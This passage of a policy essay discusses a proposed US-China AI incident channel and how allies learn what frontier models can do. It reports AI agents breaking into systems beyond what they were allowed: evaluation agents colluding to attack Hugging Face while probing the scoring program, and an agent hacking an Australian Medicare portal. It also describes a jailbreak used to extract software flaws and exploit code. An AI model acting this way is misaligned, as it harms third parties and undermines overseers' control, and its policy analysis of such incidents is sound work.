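|---|---|---|
| Domestic duty to report | Governments learn of incidents from companies | No federal duty in the United States; powers spread over several agencies in China |
| Threshold | Officials know when to warn | An American proposal, but no agreed definition |
| Named office on each side | Someone answers at any hour | None named |
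| Message format | Translators and engineers can read a warning quickly | None published |
| Authentication | The receiver knows the message is genuine | None published |
| Secrecy rules | Neither side leaks the details | None published |
| Promise about use | The sender does not suffer for its honesty | None published |

A week after the two governments announced the channel in September 2026, Bessent was still planning to propose a notification process and thought Beijing would agree, according to *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026). The governments had therefore agreed to have a channel but not on how to run it. Neither has since reported sending a message through it.

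In *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, Lee and Hedlin consider the lack of information from companies the more urgent problem. No US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents, and bills to require it have stalled in Congress. The White House accord that the large companies signed in September sets no reporting deadline and does not require them to notify regulators. Trump's Super Intelligence Force is designing ways to report AI incidents, but it cannot make rules.

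Some US states have their own laws on reporting AI incidents. California gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. But the law covers a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured, so it would probably not have applied to an agent that broke into a foreign government's website.

Beijing has more power over its companies, but Lee and Hedlin point out that it divides oversight among the Cyberspace Administration, the industry ministry, the planning commission and others. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a Slovenian version of their essay in Delo, adds that many of China's best technical experts work at private institutes that cannot demand a company's internal logs. China requires network operators to report serious cyber incidents within hours, which helps Beijing learn of an attack on a Chinese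 hospital, but not of an attack by a Chinese company's AI agent on a foreign hospital.

Karson and Koh argue in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that the two governments need not complete their domestic systems before they start setting up a channel, since negotiating one takes time. A government could begin by passing on information that companies volunteer, but it could not yet tell its rival with any confidence that no American or Chinese agent was involved in an incident.

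### Hugging Face and the Medicare portal

In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's cyber evaluations broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation's scoring program worked.

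The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to the technical report OpenAI published in August. If the platform had belonged to a Chinese ministry, Beijing would have had a week after the attack ended to form its own theory about who had ordered it.

Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that after this attack, OpenAI began to review its models' past activity and found an earlier intrusion in Australia. On 18 June, OpenAI had told an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then hacked into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public files, but OpenAI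 found no evidence that it had read patient records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what happened after the intrusion. The article dates the intrusion to 19 June because it happened early that morning, Australian time.

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
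| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the intrusion internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff at the agency that runs the portal read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw, tell Australia's signals intelligence agency and take the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national AI Safety Institute learn of it | 92 |

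According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said it wanted to finish its investigation before giving the agencies a detailed account, and it accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A duty to send a first notice within a day of discovery would have cut 28 of the 92 days. An office that answered at any hour could have cut most of the last nine. Neither measure would have shortened the period of up to 54 days before OpenAI noticed the intrusion. A domestic reporting duty therefore has to require companies to monitor their agents as well, or even prompt reports will come months after the incidents.

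Australia is an American ally, and its officials rated the incident's impact as low. A rival that learned in September of a June intrusion into a government health system would be more likely to suspect espionage.

### Where to set the threshold

The American proposal of 20 September would cover only AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) notes that the White House fact sheet that followed did not define "incident".

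Experts have proposed more specific tests. Paul Triolo's test is whether an autonomous agent gained unauthorised access, and Kyle Chan's is whether there was serious physical or economic harm. Karson and Koh define an incident as an event in which an AI system endangers life or property enough to require an urgent, large-scale response. The table applies these tests to the two incidents of 2026, as if their victims had been in the rival country, and to an attack that shuts down a hospital.

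| Incident | Triolo | Chan | Karson and Koh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | Warn | No warning | No warning |
| Hugging Face | Warn | Depends on the economic damage | Probably no warning |
| Hospital shut down | Warn | Warn | Warn |

Triolo's test would produce many messages, given that OpenAI disclosed six new AI security incidents at once in mid-September. But under the other two tests, Beijing would not be told that an agent had got into a ministry's files until it discovered the intrusion itself, when it would be most suspicious. Two thresholds would work better. A government would report any unauthorised access by an agent within a few days, and would warn at once if the incident endangered lives, stopped an essential service or looked like a military attack. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* mentions that a state could similarly use a hotline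 to explain an autonomous system's action if its rival might mistake it for an attack.

Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, according to VOA. Karson and Koh would keep attacks attributed to a state out of the channel. The distinction is useful after an investigation, but in the first hours officials may not know which kind of incident they face. They would do better to base the decision to send a message on the damage and determine the cause later. Sisson thinks both leaders should hear quickly if an incident affects nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure.

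None of these tests clearly covers a case that Bessent described to Axios, in which the Chinese model Kimi sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. In that case, an American company held the evidence of harm to China. A duty to warn could include such cases, though an American company might hesitate to tell Beijing which Chinese secrets it had received.

### Who would staff the line

Triolo thinks the channel would need dedicated technical staff, either in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. Karson and Koh suggest that the State Department lead on the American side, with CAISI supplying the expertise, and that the Foreign Ministry and the Cyberspace Administration fill the same roles in China. They prefer civilian agencies because political disputes may disrupt military contacts more easily. CAISI would need more money for this work. Lee and Hedlin put its annual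 budget at about $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart.

Diplomats who answered the channel without engineers could pass on a warning but not judge it. A related problem arose in Geneva in 2024, when Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. As a result, the talks drifted into trade and politics, according to MacCarthy and Schonander's *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026).

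The office would also have to be able to reach the companies at night. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* lists the lack of private-sector involvement among the reasons to doubt that the system would work. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes including industry representatives in the subgroups of a standing dialogue, which would agree on definitions and notification procedures and review incidents afterwards.

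### A hospital network, hour by hour

Suppose an American company is training an agent to collect health statistics. The agent breaks into the network of a 12-hospital group in Chengdu, China, and damages the server that checks passwords. It is 9 a.m. on Tuesday in Chengdu and 8 p.m. on Monday in Washington.

| Time in Chengdu | What the Chinese side knows | What the American side knows | Action |
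|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Staff cannot open patient records | Nothing; the company's logs contain the agent's commands, but nobody has read them | Hospitals switch to paper |
| 10:00 | Surgeons are cancelling operations; the cause is unclear | Nothing | Hospitals divert ambulances and report to the regulator |
| 12:00 | The intruder used rented servers in the United States and typed faster than a person could | Nothing | Beijing asks on the channel whether an AI agent is responsible and gives the servers' addresses |
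| 13:00 | Washington has received the question | The addresses and times | The American office asks the large developers to search their logs |
| 15:00 | Nothing new | One company finds a match | The company stops the agent, saves the logs and calls the office |
| 16:00 | An American company's agent was responsible, by Washington's account | The agent's route and most of its commands | Washington sends its first message |

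By 10:00, the incident is serious enough for a warning under all three tests, but only people in China know this, and they do not know that AI is involved. Washington cannot apply the threshold until 15:00. The channel therefore has to carry questions as well as warnings.

The first message might read:

> This is an urgent reply to your question of 12:00. An AI agent run by an American company entered the hospital network you named at about 08:40 Chengdu time today. The company stopped the agent at 15:05. It does not yet know whether the agent left programs behind. Block the four addresses below. We have found no sign that a government directed the agent, but we are still checking. We will write again by 20:00. The company will preserve its logs, and the last line is a digital fingerprint of them.

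The message separates what Washington knows from what it is still checking, because Beijing would not trust the next warning if a confident denial in this one turned out to be wrong. The fingerprint would let Beijing check later that nobody had altered the logs since 16:00, though it could not prove that nobody had falsified them before then.

Beijing could mistake the intrusion for an attack, especially during a crisis over Taiwan, when disabling hospitals might look like preparation for war. It might also mistake the warning for the next stage of the attack, since an enemy could use false repair instructions to do more damage. The warning should be plain text without links or attachments, and recommend only steps that Chinese engineers can check themselves. The two offices could exchange authentication codes in advance through their embassies.

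The message could also look like an excuse. An intelligence agency that had attacked the hospitals might blame a runaway AI agent, and Beijing would notice that Washington admitted the American origin only after Chinese investigators had found it. Washington could make its account more credible by explaining in a second message exactly which software flaw the agent had used, because a real attacker would want to keep that flaw secret for another attack.

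This timetable assumes that the company finds the match two hours after receiving the addresses. OpenAI took a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended. At the pace of the Medicare case, Beijing would have waited almost 12 weeks for the first message. There may also be no company to ask. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* points out that some incidents, such as state-run influence campaigns, leave no trace in any developer's systems. A criminal who ran the agent on a downloaded open-weight model would also leave no trace there.

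An accurate message can still harm the sender. If Washington described the flaw, Chinese state hackers could use it against American hospitals that had not yet repaired it. Chinese rules require suppliers of network products to report newly found flaws to the industry ministry within 48 hours, and Western researchers suspect that some of these reports reach state hackers. The American company might also face lawsuits or sanctions in China. The two governments could promise to use technical details only for defence and repair, to give notice before publishing them, and not to treat a message as an admission that the state was responsible. Neither government could easily check how the other used the details, so the sender would sometimes have to repair its own systems before sharing them.

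Triolo also expects that how long the channel lasts will depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. In the Australian case, publicity became an issue early. Within three days of confirming the flaw, the agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement.

### Why some lines worked

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Washington and Moscow found that ordinary diplomatic messages took too long. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, recalled giving messages to a telegraph runner and hoping he would not stop to chat with a girl on the way. In June 1963 the two governments agreed on a direct line, which carried text because officials thought speech was easier to misunderstand. Operators sent test messages every hour.

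In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, and American aircraft took off towards it. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to Moscow to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, why they were flying, so that the Soviets would not think the United States was joining the war. An AI incident channel would have much the same purpose.

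The accidents agreement of September 1971 required each side to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. Each side also had to report unidentified objects on its missile warning systems if these could create such a risk, and to announce some missile tests in advance. Either side could ask for information about an unexplained incident. In an argument reprinted by Homeland Security News Wire, Christian Ruhl recommends this agreement and the hotline as models for AI because similar arrangements would not require the two sides to discuss chip controls. The duty to report unexplained events is particularly useful because a government could meet it before it knew the cause.

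In the late 1960s, American and Soviet warships often manoeuvred close to each other and pointed guns at each other. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 banned mock attacks, gave ships common signals and required the two navies to meet every year to review incidents. American officials counted more than 100 serious incidents a year in the late 1960s and about 40 a year by the early 1980s, though other changes at sea may have contributed to the decline. The meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, partly because naval officers ran them and kept them out of the news.

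Washington and Moscow agreed in September 1987 to set up the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which are staffed day and night and mostly exchange routine treaty notifications. A State Department official directs the American centre, with a serving military officer as deputy. Karson and Koh suggest that a similar centre for AI could have a deputy from CAISI instead of the armed forces. The staff are used to sending and translating messages, so the two countries could later add other subjects. In October 2016, Washington used this link to warn Moscow against cyber interference in the American election, and Moscow received the warning, although the link gave Washington no way to enforce it.

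The United States and China have also had crisis lines, but China has not always used them. According to Karson and Koh, American calls on the hotline between the two capitals went unanswered in 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and in 2001, after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan. In February 2023, when an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, Beijing did not use the separate line between the defence ministries. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that China had suspended the hotline in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Karson and Koh say that China never formally suspended the defence line but made it unusable in practice by cancelling other military talks.

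The difference comes from how the lines are run, not from their equipment. Soviet and American staff exchanged messages or met regularly, so using a line in a crisis did not require a political decision to resume contact. A call on the defence line between Washington and Beijing must be arranged with 48 hours' notice, which gives Beijing a chance to refuse each one. A Chinese officer who answers may also lack the authority to say anything until the leadership has agreed on a position.

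Beijing has had reasons to stay silent in a crisis. Its officers have long suspected that reliable crisis lines would encourage the United States to take more risks near the Chinese coast, and refusing a call is an easy way to express anger. Moscow had more reason to talk, because it had nuclear forces on alert and stood to lose a great deal from a misunderstanding. An AI accident is closer to the Soviet case, because the AI agent might be damaging Chinese hospitals and silence would delay the repair. Karson and Koh see signs that Beijing takes this danger seriously, such as China's 2025 national emergency plan, which lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

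However, China may continue to break off contact. It also cancelled meetings under the 1998 maritime consultation agreement after Pelosi's visit, and Godek and Elmgren use that agreement as the model for their AI dialogue. A separate working group of the two defence ministries met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026 to discuss crisis communication, according to UA.News. If both channels are used and the two offices in each capital don't share every message immediately, one office may hear that an incident was an accident while the other prepares for an attack.

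The two governments could start with a daily test message and a monthly exchange about minor incidents. Their staff would learn each other's terms before a serious incident, and each government would soon find out whether the other kept answering during a dispute over Taiwan or tariffs.

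## Telling allies what frontier AI models can do

An incident channel carries news of something that has already gone wrong. American allies also want to know what a new model can do before anyone misuses it, so that they can repair their networks. Most have no frontier model of their own, so they have to learn this from others.

### Four things an ally may receive

A government that asks about a new model may receive a warning, test results, access for its own testers, or access to use the model in its work.

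| What the ally receives | Who decides | What the ally can check | What the giver risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | The agency or company that issues it | Little beyond the sender's past record | Its credibility, if the danger does not appear |
| Test results | Whoever ran the tests, often with the developer's consent; Washington, if it has classified them | The method and the arithmetic | Showing how to get the most out of a model and which attacks now work |
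| Access for testing | The developer, unless its government requires a licence | Most claims, for one version and a limited time | Leaks, stolen accounts and embarrassing findings |
| Access for use | The developer and its government | How well the model works on the ally's own systems | Misuse, copying by distillation and the loss of a bargaining advantage |

An agency can issue a warning quickly and without revealing its sources, but the recipients may not learn which systems to repair first. Test results are more useful for deciding that. If the testers also share their tasks, an ally can run them on an older public model and compare the result with the published score. A match would be some evidence that the new model's scores are sound too.

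Testers with hands-on access can choose their own tasks, but their results depend on which version of the model they receive. A model with its safeguards on refuses many requests for help with hacking, so testers need a version without safeguards to measure its full ability. They need the version the public will use if they want to know how well the safeguards work.

A ministry that can use a frontier model itself can search its own software for flaws without relying on anyone else's test results. However, it may come to depend on a tool that the supplier or Washington can withdraw.

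### British tests of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It judged the model too good at finding software flaws for general release, so it offered the model to selected organisations for defensive use through Project Glasswing. The British government's AI Security Institute tested the model before this limited release and published its findings in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

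In some of the tests, a model has to break into a target and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish "The Last Ones", the simulated attack on a corporate network, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. On average it completed 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

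The model failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary office computers on the way, so the failure did not show whether it could attack industrial equipment. Anthropic then gave the AI Security Institute a newer version of the same model. In May, the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that this version had finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. An ally that had planned around the first report would have underestimated the model within weeks.

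The simulated networks were easier targets than many real ones. They had no active defenders, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and the testers had given it access to the network. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once inside, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

The institute also estimates how fast such abilities are growing by measuring the length of the tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time. In February 2026 it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than that trend, and the institute does not know whether a faster one has begun. It has only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the tests are too easy to show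 the limit of its ability.

### Turning results into a briefing

Suppose British officials want to use the April results to brief a German ministry responsible for hospital networks. They should choose claims that bear on what the ministry has to decide. It may be considering whether to bring forward repairs, so it needs to know which kinds of network are at risk and how soon criminals might have a similar model. The 73 per cent score helps little with either question. The simulated attack is more relevant because it resembles what a criminal would do.

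Some striking claims about AI capabilities are of little use to an ally because they leave out key details. For example, *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Mythos found vulnerabilities in classified American systems within hours during a government test. An ally would need to know how serious the flaws were and what access the model had at the start. The US government would be unlikely to share these details, since they would expose weaknesses in its own systems.

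The officials should then separate what they measured from what they infer, so that a German expert who rejects a forecast can still use the measurement. They measured that the model finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. If they say it could take over a small company's network, they are making a judgement, because they assume that the simulation resembles such a network. If they predict that criminals will have a comparable model within a year, that forecast rests on different evidence, such as how far open-weight models trail closed ones.

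Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. If the attempts were independent, three successes are consistent with a true success rate of about 7 to 65 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, and six with 26 to 88 per cent. These ranges overlap, so the results on "The Last Ones" alone do not prove that the newer version was better, but its success on "Cooling Tower" is further evidence that it was. The ranges do not account for possible differences between real and simulated networks, which the officials have to explain in words.

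Words for probability can mislead allies. "Likely" means a probability of 55 to 80 per cent in American intelligence reports and 55 to 75 per cent in British ones, and a German translator may not attach a number at all. Printing the number beside the word is safer.

Next, the officials remove details that would help an attacker, such as the prompts they used and any unpatched software flaws. But they can cut too much: if the hospitals run a product with a serious flaw, the ministry needs to know the product's name and how to protect it. The officials also remove anything that would identify a secret source. Intelligence agencies often write a second version of a report, called a tearline, which leaves out the sources so that more people may read it.

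The agency that produced a piece of classified or restricted information normally decides which foreign governments may see it (its "releasability"), and recipients may not pass it on without that agency's consent. If the British briefing drew on a secret American test, Britain would have to ask the United States before telling Germany. A document that the United States has released only to its closest intelligence partners cannot go to Germany or Japan. The developer may also have imposed conditions in return for access. Settling all this before drafting saves time.

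Finally, the two sides agree on who will answer questions, when the next update is due and whether the ministry will report what it finds. The text the ministry receives might read:

> In April 2026, we tested Claude Mythos Preview in a simulated attack on a company's network. It gained full control in 3 of 10 attempts. The network had no defenders, and we had given the model access to it. We think it highly likely (80 to 90 per cent) that the model could do the same to a small, poorly protected company. We do not know whether it could do so to a well-defended one. These findings apply only to the version we tested. We will write again within a week of testing a new version.

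The 80 to 90 per cent is invented for the example. The institute expressed its own judgement without a figure.

American test results became harder to share in June 2026. On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order that asks companies to show new models to the government up to 30 days before release. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, he divided the testing among several security agencies, including the National Security Agency, instead of giving the central role to the Commerce Department's institute, CAISI. The agencies had 60 days to design a classified process for measuring models. Officials also told CAISI to pause its public reports while they carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The Office of Senator Budd (2026) published a letter to two White House officials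 about those reports.

CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its mandate, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to lead unclassified evaluations. Any ally could read such results on the center's website, but officials have to release classified results country by country. The institute later published an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, so the pause either ended or did not cover everything. However, allies learned nothing new about American models from that assessment.

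### The Five Eyes statement of 22 June

The Five Eyes are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share more intelligence with one another than with other allies. On 22 June 2026 the heads of their cyber security agencies published a joint warning about frontier AI. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote in the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026).

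They urged companies and public bodies to disconnect systems that do not need to be online, install security updates faster, replace unsupported software, restrict access to critical systems and rehearse their response to a breach. They acknowledged that none of this advice was new. They did not name any model or cite any test, so readers could not tell what had convinced them the matter was urgent.

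The agencies also did not define what would happen within months. In the sentence before, they had predicted that frontier models would exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence. Regan, in *AI could breach government and business defenses in months*, interpreted this as a warning that models whose attacks could overwhelm governments and businesses were months away. The agencies may have believed this, but they did not write it. Because they left the event vague, nobody can check whether the forecast was right.

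A public warning reaches people who would never receive a classified briefing. Olivia Shen of the University of Sydney told CNN that large corporations already invest in security, but that small and medium-sized businesses would be "like sitting ducks". Governments outside the Five Eyes could also read it the same day. The Five Eyes agencies may have exchanged test results privately as well, and they described their partnership as "deep and transparent". But ten days before the warning, Washington had barred citizens of its four partners from the newest American models.

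### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released two versions of one new model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners for cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, known as a jailbreak, and used it to make the model identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. The American government learned of the researchers' report and sent Anthropic an order on the evening of Friday 12 June.

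| Point | What is established |
|---|---|
| Agency | The Commerce Department, through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) |
| Instrument | An "is informed" letter, by which BIS tells one company in confidence that it needs an export licence |
| Provisions cited | 15 C.F.R. § 744.22 and 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1) |
| Scope | All foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff |
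| Partial relief | 26 June, for Mythos 5 and listed organisations only |
| End | Controls lifted on 30 June; access back on 1 July |

An American official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, revealing the legal provisions that Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* analyses. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, lawyers at Greenberg Traurig considered the letter the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. According to Just Security, the Commerce Department had mostly sent such letters to companies that export chips and chip-making equipment to China.

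Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply and no way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and said its other models were unaffected. That implies a foreign organisation that still had April's Mythos Preview could keep using it.

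The legal basis was doubtful. One of the provisions officials cited covers military intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, yet they applied it to citizens of every country. Export rules also cover the release of a technology, but a person who sends a question to Fable 5 never sees the model's weights or code. Treating the reply as a release is "a considerable stretch", according to the essay in the Harvard Law Review. A company sued over this on 23 June. The Office of Representative Liccardo (2026) also questioned the Commerce Department about what appeared to be a worldwide licence requirement.

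Three days after the letter, Trump arrived in Évian, France, for a summit with the other G7 leaders. Gizmodo pointed out that he had just shut out their countries' citizens along with those of Russia and Iran. The British institute had helped Anthropic test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, and the order as worded excluded the institute's foreign staff too. But it covered the models themselves and did not mention the results that testers already had, so they could presumably keep discussing those.

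Public evidence suggests that the jailbreak was less dangerous than officials feared. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model it tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same attack code. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also called the threat overstated in an open letter, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

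The administration said Anthropic had failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, made a broader argument for intervention. It argued that Fable 5 would be dangerous if people could easily remove its safeguards, because Anthropic itself had judged the version with fewer safeguards too dangerous to publish. This is a sound reason to test safeguards, but Amazon's technique exposed only a narrow set of abilities, and nobody had found a general way round the safeguards by the end of June.

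Anthropic trained a filter that it says blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls after 18 days, he reserved the right to reimpose them if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, which include working with the government on standards for future releases and reporting malicious activity. He did not set criteria for reimposing the controls or promise notice, so allies cannot predict when they might lose access again.

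### Selected organisations and the NATO summit in Ankara

Anthropic had been widening access to Mythos before the order. In the first half of June it expanded Project Glasswing by about 150 organisations in 15 countries, some of them in the European Union, according to International Business Times UK's *Why OpenAI And Anthropic Have Suddenly Become NATO's Most Powerful New Weapons*.

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to organisations on a list that he could change "at any time", as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The organisations, which Anthropic described as American, could also let their foreign employees use the model. Anthropic was still discussing its foreign partners with the US government on 30 June. For those few days, the German government could not use the model to look for flaws, although a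 German engineer at a listed American company could.

The White House had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a few government-approved partners. OpenAI agreed but objected to making this the normal procedure, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026).

NATO's leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, a week after the controls ended. Several European governments, including Germany's, had wanted Mythos since April, and EU institutions had openly demanded access. At first Anthropic had let only a few countries, including Britain, run evaluations. The official agenda barely covered the matter, and Stanciuc expected the arguments to happen in the corridors. Helen Popp, Estonia's ambassador for cyber affairs, thought NATO had to adapt because AI was changing the threats it faced. She argued that the allies, if they moved first, could use any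 capability their adversaries had.

NATO could do little about access because Washington and the companies decide it country by country, and NATO owns no frontier model. The dispute continued after the controls ended because European governments worried less about the 18 days than about relying on systems that Washington could withdraw whenever its priorities changed.

One response is to build alternatives. The German defence company Helsing and the French developer Mistral are working together on AI for weapons and military planning under a 2025 agreement. They made the agreement before Mythos existed, so the dispute cannot have caused it, but the dispute may bring them more government money.

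### Britain, Germany and Japan compared

| | Britain | Germany and the EU | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| The June warning | Signed it | Could read the public text | Could read the public text |
| Test results | Produces its own | British reports; documents that EU law requires from developers | British reports; exchanges with other institutes |
| Access for testing | Mythos Preview and Fable 5's safeguards, before release | Germany not among the first countries to test Mythos; the EU has had legal powers since August 2026 | An agreement to cooperate with Anthropic, but no right to any particular model |
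| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 to 30 June | Cut off | Cut off | Cut off |

The June order affected Britain even though it belongs to the Five Eyes. Britain's advantage is a team of testers whom American companies find useful. Anthropic said the British and American institutes it worked with had "materially improved the security of our systems". Anthropic benefits from saying so, but it also had the British institute test Fable 5 later. Australia is in the Five Eyes too, yet when OpenAI's agent intruded into the Medicare portal, the company reported it to an inbox for tips from the public.

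The European Union relies on law. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information about general-purpose models on the EU market, test them itself and fine developers that refuse. This could make Europe's access more dependable than Britain's, which rests on goodwill. But a company can avoid these duties by keeping a model off the European market, and Washington can forbid it from offering the model there. The law is therefore weakest for models that the developer or Washington restricts because they are dangerous.

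Japan founded an AI Safety Institute in February 2024. In October 2025 the institute agreed with Anthropic to cooperate on evaluation. Japan hosts large American forces and faces Chinese hackers, so it needs early information at least as much as the European allies do. But it has neither the EU's legal powers nor Britain's place in the Five Eyes.

The main multilateral link is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Ten members started it in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and renamed it in December 2025. They are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, France, Kenya and the European Union. They run tests together and compare how choices such as a task's wording or translation change the result. This helps a Japanese expert interpret a British score, but membership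 does not give a government the right to test an unreleased model.

Companies also brief foreign governments directly. They know their models best, and they can speak without waiting for officials to clear a text. However, they choose which tests to describe, and they are trying to sell the product to the same governments. A ministry receiving such a briefing should ask how many attempts the company made, which version it tested, whether the safeguards were on and whether an outside tester has seen the logs.

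American officials are likely to learn what new frontier models can do before allied officials. On 30 June, Anthropic promised the US government expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. It also promised to share its reports on hostile activity before publishing them, and to provide staff to work beside government testers. It made no comparable public promise to any ally.

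### Whether to restrict or share

Every additional user increases the risk of a leak. If each of 150 organisations independently had a 0.5 per cent chance a year of letting a criminal or a spy use its account, there would be a 53 per cent chance of this happening at least once in a year. With 15 organisations, the chance would be 7 per cent. An intruder could also use the account to distil the model. But a developer can close a stolen account once it notices the theft, and outside organisations can use the model without having its weights.

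Washington may have another reason to hold back. According to the Center for AI Safety, the Financial Times reported that the NSA was using Mythos to conduct cyber attacks. If that is true, an ally that used Mythos to search the software the NSA targets might find and fix the flaws the NSA relies on. American officials could hardly give this reason in public, so an ally cannot tell how much it affects their decision.

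One argument for telling allies what frontier models can do is that allies share networks. American forces abroad use local power and telephone companies, and American hospitals buy European software. When a German engineer repairs a flaw, the repair may protect both Germany and the United States. Another argument is that outside testers find weaknesses that a company has missed in its own safeguards.

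Because open-weight models trail the leading closed ones, holding back a dangerous model can protect a network for some months, but only if its owner uses that time to repair it. An ally that gets only a general warning will repair less than one that can run the model on its own systems. The best use of the delay would be to give foreign testing institutes and the operators of critical networks early access, with records of what they do, while keeping the model from the public. Project Glasswing was close to this arrangement before the order of 12 June.

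### Britain and the McMahon Act

The United States has cut a close ally off from a dangerous technology before. British scientists helped build the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, and in 1944 Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed to continue full collaboration after the war. Hardly anyone in Congress knew of the agreement. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 barred Americans from sharing information about nuclear weapons with any foreign country, including Britain.

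Fear of spies strengthened the case for the law. In March 1946, while Congress was debating it, British police arrested the physicist Alan Nunn May, who had passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union. In 1950 they arrested Klaus Fuchs, who had passed on much more while working at the American laboratory at Los Alamos, and talks on restoring cooperation collapsed. An ally's scientists had leaked secrets, but Fuchs had given away the most important ones before 1946, so the law came too late to protect them.

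British ministers secretly decided in January 1947 to build their own atomic bomb. Britain tested one in October 1952 and successfully tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1957. The next summer, Congress amended the law so that the United States could share weapon designs with an ally that had made "substantial progress" on its own weapons. Only Britain qualified. The two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July 1958, and it remains in force.

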